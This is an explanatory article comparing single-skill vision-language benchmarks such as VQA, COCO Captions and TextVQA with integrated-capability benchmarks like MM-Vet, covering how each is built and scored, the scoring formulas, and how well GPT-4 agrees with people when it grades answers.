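# Integrated-capability benchmarks for multimodal AI models, compared with single-skill tests

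## What did single-skill tests measure, and why did they stop being enough?

Large multimodal models are language models that also take images and answer in text. An integrated-capability benchmark tests these models mostly with questions that need several skills at once, and labels each question with the skills it needs. A question about a photographed supermarket shelf may require the model to read two price tags, match each to its carton and compare the prices per litre. The best-known benchmark of this kind is *MM-Vet*, by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), which researchers have used since 2023. Before that, they mostly relied on single-skill benchmarks, which are large sets of questions that mainly need one or two skills, such as recognising objects or reading text. The standard ones were VQA and its successor VQAv2 for questions about photographs, COCO Captions for describing images,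 and TextVQA for reading text in images. They date from 2015 to 2019, and their scoring rules suit the systems of those years.

### The parts of a multimodal model

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder, a neural network already trained on many pictures, turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each small patch. A connector converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence and writes its answer. In LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and the trained matrix W gives each image vector the same length as a word vector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced this matrix with a small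 two-layer network in the next version, LLaVA-1.5. Other connectors compress the image first; the one in Flamingo, a 2022 model, reduces any picture to 64 vectors. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of connector matters. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) cites one group that credits its connector with large gains and another that found the connector's effect nearly negligible compared with that of image resolution and the number of image vectors. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the three-part layout with a newer encoder and language model, and *Where to Connect?* (2026) still describes the layout as typical in November 2026. The language model matters most for testing because it can answer with a word, a sentence or an essay.

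### Questions about photographs: VQA and VQAv2

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question in ordinary language and has to answer in words. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large benchmark for this task, using 204,721 photographs from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes, and 50,000 clip-art scenes. Crowd workers wrote three questions for each picture, more than 760,000 in all. They were told to write questions that any human could easily answer but that would stump a "smart robot" that could already name every object in the scene. One of their questions was "How many slices of pizza are there?"

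Ten other workers then answered each question. They had to give "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and they complied: for the photographs, 89% of the answers are a single word, and 38% of the questions have a plain yes or no as their answer. A model's answer earns

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1)

where *n* is the number of workers who gave exactly that answer. Three matching workers are enough for full marks. Before the comparison, the scoring program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and deletes punctuation and articles. To keep machine scores consistent with human ones, it also applies the formula to each of the ten possible sets of nine answers and takes the average. In effect an answer that one worker gave is worth 0.3, an answer from two workers 0.6, from three 0.9, and from four or more 1. If six people call a wall "white", three call it "tan" and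 one calls it "off-white", a model gets 1, 0.9 or 0.3 depending on which of these words it picks.

Agrawal and colleagues chose exact matching over softer measures of similarity because those tend to group words that a test must keep apart, such as "left" and "right". They also rejected the standard measures from machine translation because those work on sentences, and nearly every answer in this test was one word. Exact matching also suited the systems of the time. The best model in the paper picked from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data rather than writing its own. It scored 58.2% on the photographs, compared with 83.3% for people.

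*Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field's datasets and methods, pointed out that the scoring formula can give full marks to two opposite answers, as when five workers say "yes" and five say "no". The review also judged the formula a poor fit for datasets with longer answers, such as Visual7W, where 27% of answers have three or more words.

A more damaging problem was that models could guess many answers from the question alone. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) made guessing harder, though still possible, by giving questions a second photograph. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and chose one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. They could find none for 22% of the questions, for example because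 hardly any photographs show a banana that is not yellow. The new dataset, VQAv2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs on some 200,000 images and keeps the old scoring formula. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the new ones, rising to 59.1% after training on the full new set.

VQA scores largely measured how well a model recognised objects, colours and numbers. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) gives "What animal is this?" and "What color is the bowl?" as typical questions. It also cites a survey in which crowd workers guessed how old a person must be to answer each of 10,000 VQA questions. By their estimate, a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. The estimate is rough because nobody tested the questions on children, but it is consistent with how simple the questions look.

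### Descriptions: COCO Captions

In the second classic task, image captioning, the model must describe a photograph in a sentence. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) presents a dataset of just over a million captions for about 164,000 COCO images, with five captions for most images and forty for a sample of 5,000. Caption writers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, and avoid guessing what had happened before or what anyone might be saying. A typical caption is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building."

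Two correct captions seldom match word for word, so exact matching can't score them reliably. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduced a metric of the same name for this task. A caption scores higher the more it resembles what most people write about the same image. The scoring program splits the model's caption and each human caption into all their runs of one to four consecutive words. A run's weight rises with the number of times it occurs in that caption and falls with the number of images in the whole dataset whose captions contain it, so "bald eagle" gets a high weight and "in a" gets almost none. The program then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's weighted list matches each human one, and averages the results over the human captions and the four run lengths.

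CIDEr thus measures agreement with a consensus rather than quality. One photograph in the paper shows a shaggy cow. "A cow is standing in a field" is close to what most people wrote. Another person wrote "This horned creature is getting his picture taken", which is also true but shares hardly any phrases with the other captions. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledged that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like".

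The COCO evaluation server uses CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to game because it limits the credit for repeating a phrase and multiplies the score by a length penalty, exp(−*d*²/72), where *d* is the difference in words between the model's caption and the human one. A caption six words too long keeps about 61% of its score, and one thirty words too long keeps about 0.0004%. This is a sensible guard against padding in one-sentence captions, but it means that even an accurate paragraph about the picture scores almost nothing. Human captions do not match each other very closely by this measure either. Chen and colleagues scored one extra human caption per image against the five others and got 0.854, where 10 would mean identical captions.

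### Text in pictures: TextVQA

VQA contains few questions about written words, although people with impaired vision ask many. In an earlier study of such users, up to 21% of questions involved reading, such as the temperature setting of an oven or the value of a banknote. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced TextVQA, which has 45,336 questions on 28,408 images from categories that tend to contain writing, such as billboards and traffic signs. For example, one question about a photograph of an aircraft is "What does it say near the star on the tail of the plane?", and the answer is "jet". Ten people answered each question, and TextVQA uses the same scoring formula as VQA.

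The first TextVQA results show how little a score on one single-skill test could reveal about another skill. Pythia, which had state-of-the-art results on VQAv2 at the time (68.7%), scored 13.0% on TextVQA. Adding a module for optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in an image, raised its score to 26.6%, compared with 85.0% for people.

### A correct answer that scores zero

The scoring formula failed once models began to answer in sentences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, LLaVA, at an early stage of its training, was shown a picture of a man and asked, "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?" It replied, "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." Suppose all ten annotators had written "yellow". The scoring program removes the capital letter, the full stop and the two articles, which leaves "man is wearing yellow shirt". No annotator gave that answer, so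 *n* is 0 and the score is min(0/3, 1) = 0.

Liu and colleagues then added one instruction to the question: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The same model replied "Yellow." After the same clean-up, this matches all ten annotators' answers, so the score is min(10/3, 1) = 1. The model had recognised the colour correctly both times, and its score rose from 0 to 1 only because it phrased the answer differently.

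This happens with real benchmark answers too. *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) lists several, including "The white substance is icing" where the reference answer was "icing", and "They are surfing on a wave" where it was "surfing". Even "A cell phone" is marked wrong when the reference answer is "phone".

One fix for exact matching is to accept any answer that contains the reference word. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) calls this version more practical and reports that evaluators use it more often. But a long response can contain the right word by chance, as *MagiC* (2025) notes. If the correct answer is "yellow", the response "His shirt is blue, but his neighbour's is yellow" would pass. This method also still rejects synonyms, such as "tan" for "brown". *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using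 Large Language Models* (2023) instead used a language model to compare each answer with the human answers, which recovered most of the correct answers that exact matching had rejected. A language model used this way is called a model grader, and most benchmarks of combined skills with free-text answers depend on one.

### Why testing changed around 2023

A better grader for VQA would have solved only part of the problem. By 2023, models were doing things that no item in the classic tests covered. Yu and colleagues mention solving sums written on a blackboard, answering questions about events and celebrities in news photographs, and explaining visual jokes. To explain a joke, a model has to recognise what is in the picture, know why the combination is funny, and explain it clearly in a few sentences. One picture in MM-Vet shows three children at a board, with the question "What will the girl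 on the right write on the board?" The model must find the right child, read what she has written so far and finish the calculation. Even combined, scores on VQAv2, COCO Captions and TextVQA do not predict success on this question, because none of the three includes arithmetic or checks whether a model can use the result of one step in the next. At that point the evidence for the new abilities consisted mostly of impressive but selected examples, which could not show how often models succeeded.

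Good answers to the new tasks also vary widely in length. The blackboard question needs one number, while an essay about a picture needs a few hundred words. Exact matching can grade the number but not the essay. CIDEr-D penalizes differences in length, so it would need human-written essays of nearly the same length for comparison, and even then it would reward shared phrases over sound content. A single score across such tasks required a different grading method.

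Meanwhile, developers had started to train models on the benchmarks' own question sets, and some models learned the answering style along with the skill. The standard example is InstructBLIP, a 2023 model whose training mix included VQAv2. Asked "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail." about a picture, it answered "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this to two causes. The training prompts never specified what kind of answer to give, and InstructBLIP's developers had trained only the connector, not the language model, so a small component had to control the length of every answer.

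The ranking of the models therefore depended on the type of test. On MME, a test with yes/no questions, InstructBLIP scored 1212.8 and the first LLaVA 809.6. On a set of conversational requests about everyday images, the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA beat the much larger InstructBLIP by 62.8 to 58.2. Neither ranking is wrong, but someone who wanted a general assistant and looked only at short-answer tests would have chosen InstructBLIP, even though it replies "yes" to a request for an explanation.

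Liu and colleagues also recorded how each successive change to LLaVA affected its scores on different tests. One step added training questions from GQA, a large set of questions about objects and their relations (Hudson and Manning, 2019). The model's GQA score rose from 51.4% to 62.0%, but its MM-Vet score rose only from 30.3% to 30.7%, a gain of about one question out of 218. Two steps later, they replaced the language model with one nearly twice the size, and GQA rose by 1.3 points while MM-Vet rose by 5.0. A model could therefore gain ten points on a single-skill test almost entirely by getting better at that test's questions.

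This evidence is limited because it comes from one family of models and each step happened only once. Training data from the classic tests also helped on another benchmark, since adding VQAv2 had earlier raised the MM-Vet score from 25.5% to 27.7%. The problem of clipped answers was easy to fix. Once the training questions included the instruction to answer with a single word or phrase, LLaVA-1.5 learned to give short answers on request and long ones otherwise.

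Surveys put a different explanation first, which is that the tests became saturated. A test is saturated when nearly all current models solve it, so it no longer separates them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes the history of multimodal testing as a series of ever harder examinations, driven mainly by saturation. The scores from those years only partly support this. The table compares human scores with those of a strong model from each test's first paper and of PaLI-X, which Liu and colleagues list as the best specialist system of 2023. All scores are percentages, and the models are long out of date.

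| Benchmark | People | Strong model in the first paper | Best specialist, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 83.3 (on the original VQA) | 59.1 | 86.1 |
| GQA | 89.3 | 54.1 | 72.1 |
| TextVQA | 85.0 | 26.6 | 71.4 |

VQAv2 had reached its ceiling, with a machine scoring higher than humans on questions that were supposed to be easy for any human. The scoring formula probably explains much of this, because people lose marks when they choose a less common word for the right thing. Agrawal and colleagues had already suspected that exact matching lowered the measured agreement between people, who agreed on more than 95% of yes/no questions but on fewer than 76% of the others. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of the annotators' answers can learn which word they usually choose, so gains beyond the human score may have come as much from learning the annotators' wording as from better vision.

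GQA and TextVQA were not yet saturated. In 2023 the best specialist model was still 17 points below people on GQA and 14 points below on TextVQA. If saturation had been the only problem, researchers could have dropped VQAv2 and kept using these two for some time. They built a new kind of test instead, which suggests that the abilities missing from the older tests and their unsuitable answer format mattered at least as much. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj's other complaint, that developers were tuning models to the formats and statistical shortcuts of particular benchmarks, fits the record better. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

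### How single was a single skill?

The older tests were arguably never as narrow as the "single-skill" label suggests. TextVQA is the clearest example. Singh and colleagues list five steps needed to answer one of its questions. A model has to recognize that the question is about text, find the text in the image, and convert pixels into characters. It then has to connect the text with the rest of the scene, such as by working out which text is on the tail of a plane, and decide whether to copy the words or infer something from them. In the terms of later benchmarks, this combines OCR, recognition and spatial awareness. Even the original VQA includes questions that require more than eyesight, such as "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" In a study of 10,000 VQA questions, at least three out of ten workers thought that 47% of the questions required common sense.

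Other researchers had deliberately combined skills in one test. For OK-VQA, Marino and colleagues collected 14,055 questions that need knowledge from outside the picture. One asks which American president is associated with the teddy bear in the picture. To answer "Teddy Roosevelt", a model must recognise the toy and know the story behind its name. The best system of 2019 scored 27.8%.

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) presents Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of 290,000 questions on 110,000 film scenes. Many of the questions are about why people act as they do. In one scene, a waitress arrives with plates and a guest points at another guest; the question is why the guest is pointing. The model chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons for it, and both choices must be right. Random guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. The best model in 2018 scored 44%, and people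 scored 85%.

GQA had already broken down results by skill. Hudson and Manning used a computer to generate more than 22 million questions on 113,000 images, each with a small program that lists the steps to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and returns the apple's colour. The programs allowed them to report results by type of question. The strongest model they tested scored 54.1% overall, but 81.5% on questions about whether an object is present and 46.2% on questions about relations between objects. In one respect these programs are more informative than MM-Vet's skill labels, because they also record the order of the steps.

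So the difference is one of degree, which fits Yu and colleagues' statement that standard benchmarks "typically" require one or two capabilities. Still, each of the older tests requires roughly one thing beyond recognition (reading in TextVQA, outside knowledge in OK-VQA, motives and social situations in VCR, chains of relations in GQA), and none of them covers reading, knowledge, arithmetic and writing together. GQA uses 524 sentence patterns and 1,878 possible answers, all about objects, their properties and their positions, so none of its questions requires a calculation or an explanation.

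The tests also differ in the answers they require. Answers in OK-VQA average 1.3 words. VCR asks for reasons, but the model only picks one from four options. Its designers chose multiple choice because they thought the available measures for generated text "often prefer incorrect machine-written text over correct human-written text". Five years later, language models had become good enough to grade free text. For MM-Vet, Yu and colleagues took ten images and their questions from VCR, and rewrote the questions so that the model has to compose the answer itself.

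## How is a benchmark of combined skills built?

Those ten rewritten questions are a small part of MM-Vet (short for "Multimodal Veterinarian"), which Yu and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They started from an everyday scenario, listed the skills it involves, and collected images and questions that need those skills, mostly in combination.

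### Six skills from an ordinary day

In the scenario, someone wakes up, reaches for a phone (recognition) and reads the time on it (OCR). They then find an unfamiliar grocery shop, which is opposite a stadium and beside a cinema (spatial awareness), and avoid high-calorie food because a doctor has advised them to lose weight (knowledge). One litre of milk is priced at $4 before a 20% discount, and 1.5 litres at $7 before a 25% discount. They choose the one-litre carton because it works out at $3.20 a litre rather than $3.50 (math). On the way back, someone outside the cinema points at a poster and describes a new film (language generation).

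Yu and colleagues define the six skills as follows:

- **Recognition** is identifying scenes, objects and their attributes, such as colour, material and shape. It includes counting.
- **Knowledge** covers common sense about social and visual situations, encyclopedic facts, and time-sensitive information such as news.
- **OCR** means reading the text in an image and reasoning about it.
- **Spatial awareness** is understanding how objects and pieces of text are placed in relation to each other.
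- **Language generation** is answering in a clear, engaging and informative way. The questions that test it are those that demand longer answers.
- **Math** is arithmetic, either in written equations or in problems from everyday life.

Some of these boundaries are a matter of convention. Counting tomatoes falls under recognition, not math. The definition of OCR includes reasoning about the text, which overlaps with knowledge and math. Language generation differs from the other five skills because it depends on how long the answer should be, not on what the image shows.

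### Images, questions and answers

Yu and colleagues gathered 187 images from various websites and wrote 205 questions about them. They wrote the reference answers to 155 questions and found the other 50 answers online. The ten VCR images added ten questions. Three chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a medical dataset, added three more. Each of these three questions lists 14 conditions and asks which one the X-ray shows. The total is 200 images and 218 questions, far fewer than in VQAv2.

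A reference answer joins two items with "and" if a full answer must contain both, as for an equation whose solutions are −1 and −5, and with "or" if either is enough. For example, one question shows a photograph of the prices at a petrol station and asks how many gallons of "supreme" $50 will buy. At $3.659 a gallon, the answer is about 13.665, so 13.6 and 13.7 both count as correct. Other reference answers are whole essays. GPT-4 compares each model's answer with the reference and gives it a score between 0 and 1.

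Yu and colleagues explain the labels in much less detail than the answers. They write only that they identified the skills each question requires, and they give no rules for doubtful cases. The labels are not fully consistent. For a photograph of the actress Michelle Yeoh, the question "Who is the person in the image?" is labeled as recognition and knowledge. In the copy of MM-Vet on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, the same question about the actress Yuh-Jung Youn is labeled only as recognition. So is naming the Trevi Fountain. Either choice is defensible, but the choice determines which scores a wrong answer will lower.

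### The sixteen combinations

The labels form 16 different sets, which Yu and colleagues call capability integrations. Here is one question for each, slightly shortened in places.

| Skills needed | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | How many tomatoes are there? | 5 |
| OCR | What is the license plate number? | AED-632 |
| Recognition, OCR | Is this apple organic? | Yes |
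| Recognition, spatial | What is to the left of the laptop on the right desk? | A table lamp or desk lamp |
| Recognition, knowledge | In which country was this photo taken? | Australia |
| OCR, spatial | What is to the right of the shampoo? | Conditioner |
| OCR, math | How many gallons of supreme can I get with $50? | 13.6 or 13.7 |
| Recognition, OCR, spatial | Which car is on parking spot 33? | None; it is empty |
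| Recognition, knowledge, spatial | Is the person bigger than the car? | No |
| Recognition, knowledge, generation | When would someone use this "Screaming Panda" meme? | An explanation with examples |
| OCR, spatial, math | Which is bigger on this floor plan, the double garage or the living room? | The double garage |
| OCR, knowledge, spatial | Which are producers in this food web? | Phytoplankton and seaweed |
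| OCR, spatial, generation | Summarise this table of six underground railways in at least 150 words. | An essay |
| Recognition, OCR, knowledge, generation | Can you explain this meme about putting things off? | An explanation |
| Recognition, OCR, spatial, generation | Summarise this graph of UK migration in at least 150 words. | An essay |
| Recognition, OCR, spatial, math | What will the girl on the right write on the board? | 14 |

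Two of MM-Vet's 16 skill sets contain a single skill, so 14 are combinations. Six skills could form 63 different sets (2⁶ − 1), and MM-Vet covers about a quarter of them. Math always appears with OCR, so a model that cannot read text in images will score poorly on math even if it can do the arithmetic. Math never appears with knowledge or language generation, so no question requires a model to explain a calculation at length.

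The questions are also spread unevenly. Of the first 100 in the Hugging Face copy, 24 have one label, 50 have two, 25 have three and one has four. A quarter of the 100 combine only OCR and spatial awareness. The questions that require a long answer all come after these 100, and each needs at least three skills.

### The girl at the board, step by step

The one question with four labels among those hundred is the one about the girl at the board. To get from the photograph to the number 14, a model needs four steps:

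1. It has to tell which of the children are girls (recognition).
2. It has to work out which girl is "on the right" (spatial awareness).
3. It has to read what she has written so far (OCR).
4. It has to complete her calculation (math).

Each step depends on the one before. If a model picks the wrong child, it may read and add up that child's sum correctly and still give the wrong answer. Misreading a digit in the right child's sum also leads to a wrong answer, even if the model adds correctly. Because the reference contains only the final number, a score of 0 does not show which step went wrong.

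The score for the combination of recognition, OCR, spatial awareness and math also seems to rest on this one question. In a separate comparison with Bard, Google's assistant at the time, Yu and colleagues had to drop 50 questions because Bard did not accept pictures with people's faces, and the combination no longer appeared in the results.

### From answers to scores

Let *s*ᵢ be the score between 0 and 1 for question *i*, and *N* the number of questions. The total is the average, written as a percentage:

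*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N) / *N* × 100%

The score for a skill or a combination is the same average over fewer questions. If *C* is the set of questions with the label or labels concerned, and *N*_C is their number, then

*S*_C = (sum of *s*ᵢ for all *i* in *C*) / *N*_C × 100%

For a skill, *C* contains every question that needs it, including questions that need other skills too. For a combination, *C* contains only the questions labelled with exactly those skills. For example, on a test with just three of the questions above (the tomatoes, the petrol and the girl at the board), a model that gets only the third wrong has a total score of 2/3, or 66.7%. It scores 50% for recognition because it got the tomato question right but the girl question wrong. It also scores 50% for both OCR and math because it got the petrol question right but the girl question wrong. It scores 0% for spatial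 awareness, although it may have located the girl correctly. For the combination of OCR and math, it scores 100%, because only the petrol question has exactly those two labels.

One wrong answer can therefore lower four skill scores, but it lowers only one combination score because every question belongs to exactly one combination. The total is the average of the 16 combination scores, each weighted by its share of the questions, *N*_C/*N*. It can't be calculated from the six skill scores because many questions count toward several of them. The total also depends on the mix of questions. A version of MM-Vet with more memes and fewer price lists would give the same models different totals and perhaps a different ranking. Yu and colleagues give this as a reason to look at the breakdown as well as the total.

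### MM-Vet v2

MM-Vet shows the model one image per question because most models in 2023 could not take more. A year later many could, and *MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added a seventh skill, image-text sequence understanding, for questions that require understanding several images, or alternating images and text, together. One example asks the model to name three differences between two pictures of a turtle on a reef. Another has a question followed by four frames from a video in which a dog owner jokes about the cost of the dog, using clips of Joe Biden quoting enormous sums.

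The new version of MM-Vet has 517 questions, of which 218 come from the original and 299 are new. Researchers wrote the new ones because they found that crowd workers struggled to think of questions that were both complicated and meaningful. Some are designed so that using only one skill leads to the wrong answer. In one picture, iron balls of 20 kg and 5 kg hang by ropes from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and the question is which will land first if someone cuts both ropes at the same moment and there is no air resistance. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model, answered "the same", which would be right if the balls hung at the same height. The correct answer is ball A, presumably because it hangs lower. A model has to combine the fact that weight makes no difference with the positions of the balls in the picture.

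The researchers wrote the reference answers directly for questions with short answers. For questions with long answers, GPT-4V produced a draft, and experts corrected its mistakes and rephrased it. This saves a lot of work, but it may also give an advantage to GPT-4V, which was one of the models tested, and to similar models. Experts checking a draft notice false statements more easily than omissions, so the reference answers may keep GPT-4V's choice of what to mention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the rival company Anthropic, came first, so any such advantage was not decisive, but it could still have affected scores by a few points.

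### Many skills side by side

Other teams responded to the limits of the classic tests by covering as many skills as possible, with a separate group of questions for each. The earliest of the four suites described here, *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has 14 subtasks. Ten test perception, from counting objects to identifying film posters, and four test what Fu and colleagues call cognition: common sense, arithmetic, translation and reading computer code. Each image comes with two questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". For a photograph of a down jacket, for example, the model has to say whether the jacket is suitable for cold weather and whether it is suitable for hot weather.

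A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images for which both answers are correct, so the maximum is 200. Random guessing gets about 75 (50 + 25), and a model that always says "yes" gets 50 (50 + 0). mPLUG-Owl, an early open model, scored exactly 50% and 0% on counting, the result a model gets by giving the same answer to both questions every time. One weakness is that every subtask counts equally, although some have 20 images and others 200, so an image is worth ten points in the OCR subtask but only one in the landmark subtask.

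*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has 3,217 multiple-choice questions in its revised version, in English and Chinese. Its designers first drew up a hierarchy with perception and reasoning at the top and 20 specific abilities at the bottom. They wrote 10 to 20 sample questions for each ability, and student volunteers then collected more of the same kind, so that every ability has at least 125 questions. A typical item is "How many apples are there in the image?", with the options 4, 3, 2 and 1. The model gets this question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and earns credit only if every answer is right. Random guessing would earn credit once in 256 attempts on average, compared with once in four if the question were asked only once. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe the result as an ability profile rather than a single score.

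SEED-Bench is six times larger, with 19,242 questions. In *SEED-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used other models to describe images in words, then had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the descriptions. For videos, they used existing human annotations. Human annotators chose the correct answers and assigned each question to one of 12 categories, nine for images and three for video. One question asks what we can infer about a situation, with options including that the people are admiring an engine, having car trouble or washing the car. Answering it requires recognising the people and the car and knowing what people do when a car breaks down, but the question counts only as "visual reasoning". *SEED-Bench-2* (2023) extends the scheme to 27 categories and 24,371 questions, and also tests whether models can generate images.

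*MMT-Bench* (Ying, Meng et al., 2024) is the broadest of the four. It has 31,325 multiple-choice questions in 162 subtasks, mostly adapted from existing datasets, and includes medical images, depth maps and screenshots. One sample question asks how many balloons are marked with an "8", which takes both reading and counting. Ying and colleagues label each subtask with one or more of 14 capabilities. Reading a clock, for example, needs visual recognition and document understanding. These labels are similar to MM-Vet's, but they apply to whole subtasks, and the paper reports results by subtask and by single capability, never by combination.

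### College exams and visual mathematics

MMMU groups its questions by university subject. According to Ying and colleagues, it has about 11,500 questions in 30 subjects, some multiple-choice and some open. The subjects fall into six broad areas: art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, and technology and engineering (*Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse*, 2026). The images include charts, musical scores and chemical structures. A music question might show several pairs of notes and ask which interval has the wrong name. The model would have to read the notes on the stave and know some music theory, so the question would combine at least two skills, but it would count as a music question. A later version, MMMU-Pro, removes questions that models can answer without the image.

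MathVista, also from 2023, does something similar for mathematics. A question might show a curve on a graph and ask whether it is steeper at one point than at another. The benchmark labels each question with one or more types of reasoning it needs, such as geometric, algebraic or statistical. These labels don't separate the mathematics from reading the axis or finding the right point on the curve, as MM-Vet would.

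Ying and colleagues criticise both benchmarks for being limited to scientific diagrams. That is hardly true of MMMU, which includes musical scores and questions on art, but neither benchmark tests everyday tasks such as finding the right bottle on a shelf.

### What the different labels can show

| Benchmark | What the labels describe | Separate scores for combinations? |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet and MM-Vet v2 | Every skill a question needs | Yes |
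| MME | One subtask | No |
| MMBench | One of 20 abilities | No |
| SEED-Bench | One of 12 categories | No |
| MMT-Bench | One or more capabilities for each subtask | No |
| MMMU | Academic subject | No |
| MathVista | Type of mathematical reasoning | Not with reading or other visual skills |

Only the two versions of MM-Vet let researchers examine how a model's score changes when a task needs one more skill. For example, they can compare its score on questions that need OCR and spatial awareness with its score on questions that also need math. If the second score is much lower, a plausible cause is that the model struggles with arithmetic or with combining arithmetic and the other two skills. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ in other ways. A floor plan may be harder to read than a shelf of shampoo, whether or not the question involves a calculation.

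Each combination of skills also has few questions. Fourteen of the first 100 questions in MM-Vet need exactly OCR, spatial awareness and math. If a model gets half of 14 questions right, the standard error (the typical error due to chance in which questions were chosen) is about 13 percentage points. With MMBench's 125 questions per ability, it is about 4.5. Li and colleagues considered even MME and MMBench, with fewer than 3,000 questions each at the time, too small for stable results. The main advantage of giving each question one label is that designers can collect as many questions of one kind, such as counting apples, as they like. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that most of them will have few questions.

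A single label can also mislead. If a model fails the question about the car because it mistakes the engine for a barbecue, SEED-Bench records a failure of visual reasoning, although the model failed at recognition. Subject labels don't identify the cause of a failure either. A low music score on MMMU would be a good reason not to use a model as a music tutor, but it would not show whether the model lacks music theory or cannot read a stave.

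With many narrow subtasks, researchers can instead study how tasks are related. Ying and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen-VL-Chat, separately on each of their 162 subtasks and recorded how its internal weights changed. They treated two subtasks as close if the changes were similar. They then used Kendall's tau to check whether models that did well on one subtask also did well on those close to it. Tau measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.29 over all pairs of subtasks. It hardly rose until the distance between subtasks fell below a quarter of the maximum, and it reached 0.60 for pairs within an eighth of the maximum. Results on one task therefore help predict results on another only if the two are very similar.

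Ying and colleagues still had to read the answers to find out why models failed. Specialists on their team judged the cause of up to five wrong answers per subtask from each of three models. Of the GPT-4V errors they judged, 51% came from misperceiving the image and about 10% from faulty reasoning.

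## How can free-form answers be graded?

MM-Vet's reference answers range from a licence plate number to a 150-word essay. Yu and colleagues use a single prompt to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to grade models' answers to all the questions. They instruct GPT-4 to compare each answer with the reference answer and return a score from 0.0 ("totally wrong") to 1.0 ("totally right") in steps of 0.1. The prompt then includes a table of seven graded examples, with columns for the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the score. The last row contains the new question, its reference answer and the answer to grade, with the score left blank for GPT-4 to fill in.

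### The seven examples

The instructions explain only the two ends of the scale and the words "and" and "or" in reference answers. GPT-4 has to infer from the examples what deserves a score in between. Five of them use the equation whose solutions are −1 and −5:

| Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0.0 |
| x = −1 | 0.5 |
| x = −5 | 0.5 |
| x = −5 or 5 | 0.5 |
| x = −1 or x = −5 | 1.0 |

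Giving one of the two solutions earns half the credit. The fourth row is more debatable, because "−5 or 5" contains a false solution, for which many maths teachers would take off marks, but scores the same as "−5" alone. The example suggests that a model can add a wrong guess without losing credit.

The other two examples concern a meme about Iceland and Greenland. According to the reference answer, the joke is that the countries' names are misleading, since Iceland is green and Greenland is icy, and that this has given someone trust issues. One model's answer explains the names but leaves out the trust issues, and scores 0.4. The other covers both points and scores 1.0. Exact matching would have given both answers zero, because the first is incomplete and the second is worded quite differently from the reference and adds a remark about where the humour comes from.

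Adapting the grader to a new type of question mostly means changing the examples. For MM-Vet v2, Yu and colleagues kept all seven examples and only added a marker to show where each image appears in the question.

### How closely does GPT-4 agree with people?

To test the grader, Yu and colleagues took one system's answers to 138 questions that people can mark objectively, and scored them by hand. They then calculated the mean absolute difference between the two sets of scores:

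Δ = (|*g*₁ − *h*₁| + |*g*₂ − *h*₂| + … + |*g*₁₃₈ − *h*₁₃₈|) / 138

Here *g* is the grader's score for an answer and *h* is the human score. A grader that always agreed with people would get 0, and the worst possible result is 1. They also tried keyword matching and other language models, and combined some of these models with GPT-4.

| Grader | Difference from human scores | Combined with GPT-4 |
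|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.042 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.178 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.254 | 0.148 |
| Keyword matching | 0.273 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.316 | not tested |

GPT-4's differences add up to about 5.8 points over the 138 answers. That could mean six answers graded completely wrong, or 58 answers each off by 0.1. For keyword matching, the sum is nearly 38 points. The measure ignores the direction of the errors, which matters for a model's total. If GPT-4 is too generous as often as it is too strict, the errors largely cancel, but if it is always too generous, the total on these questions is 4.2 percentage points too high.

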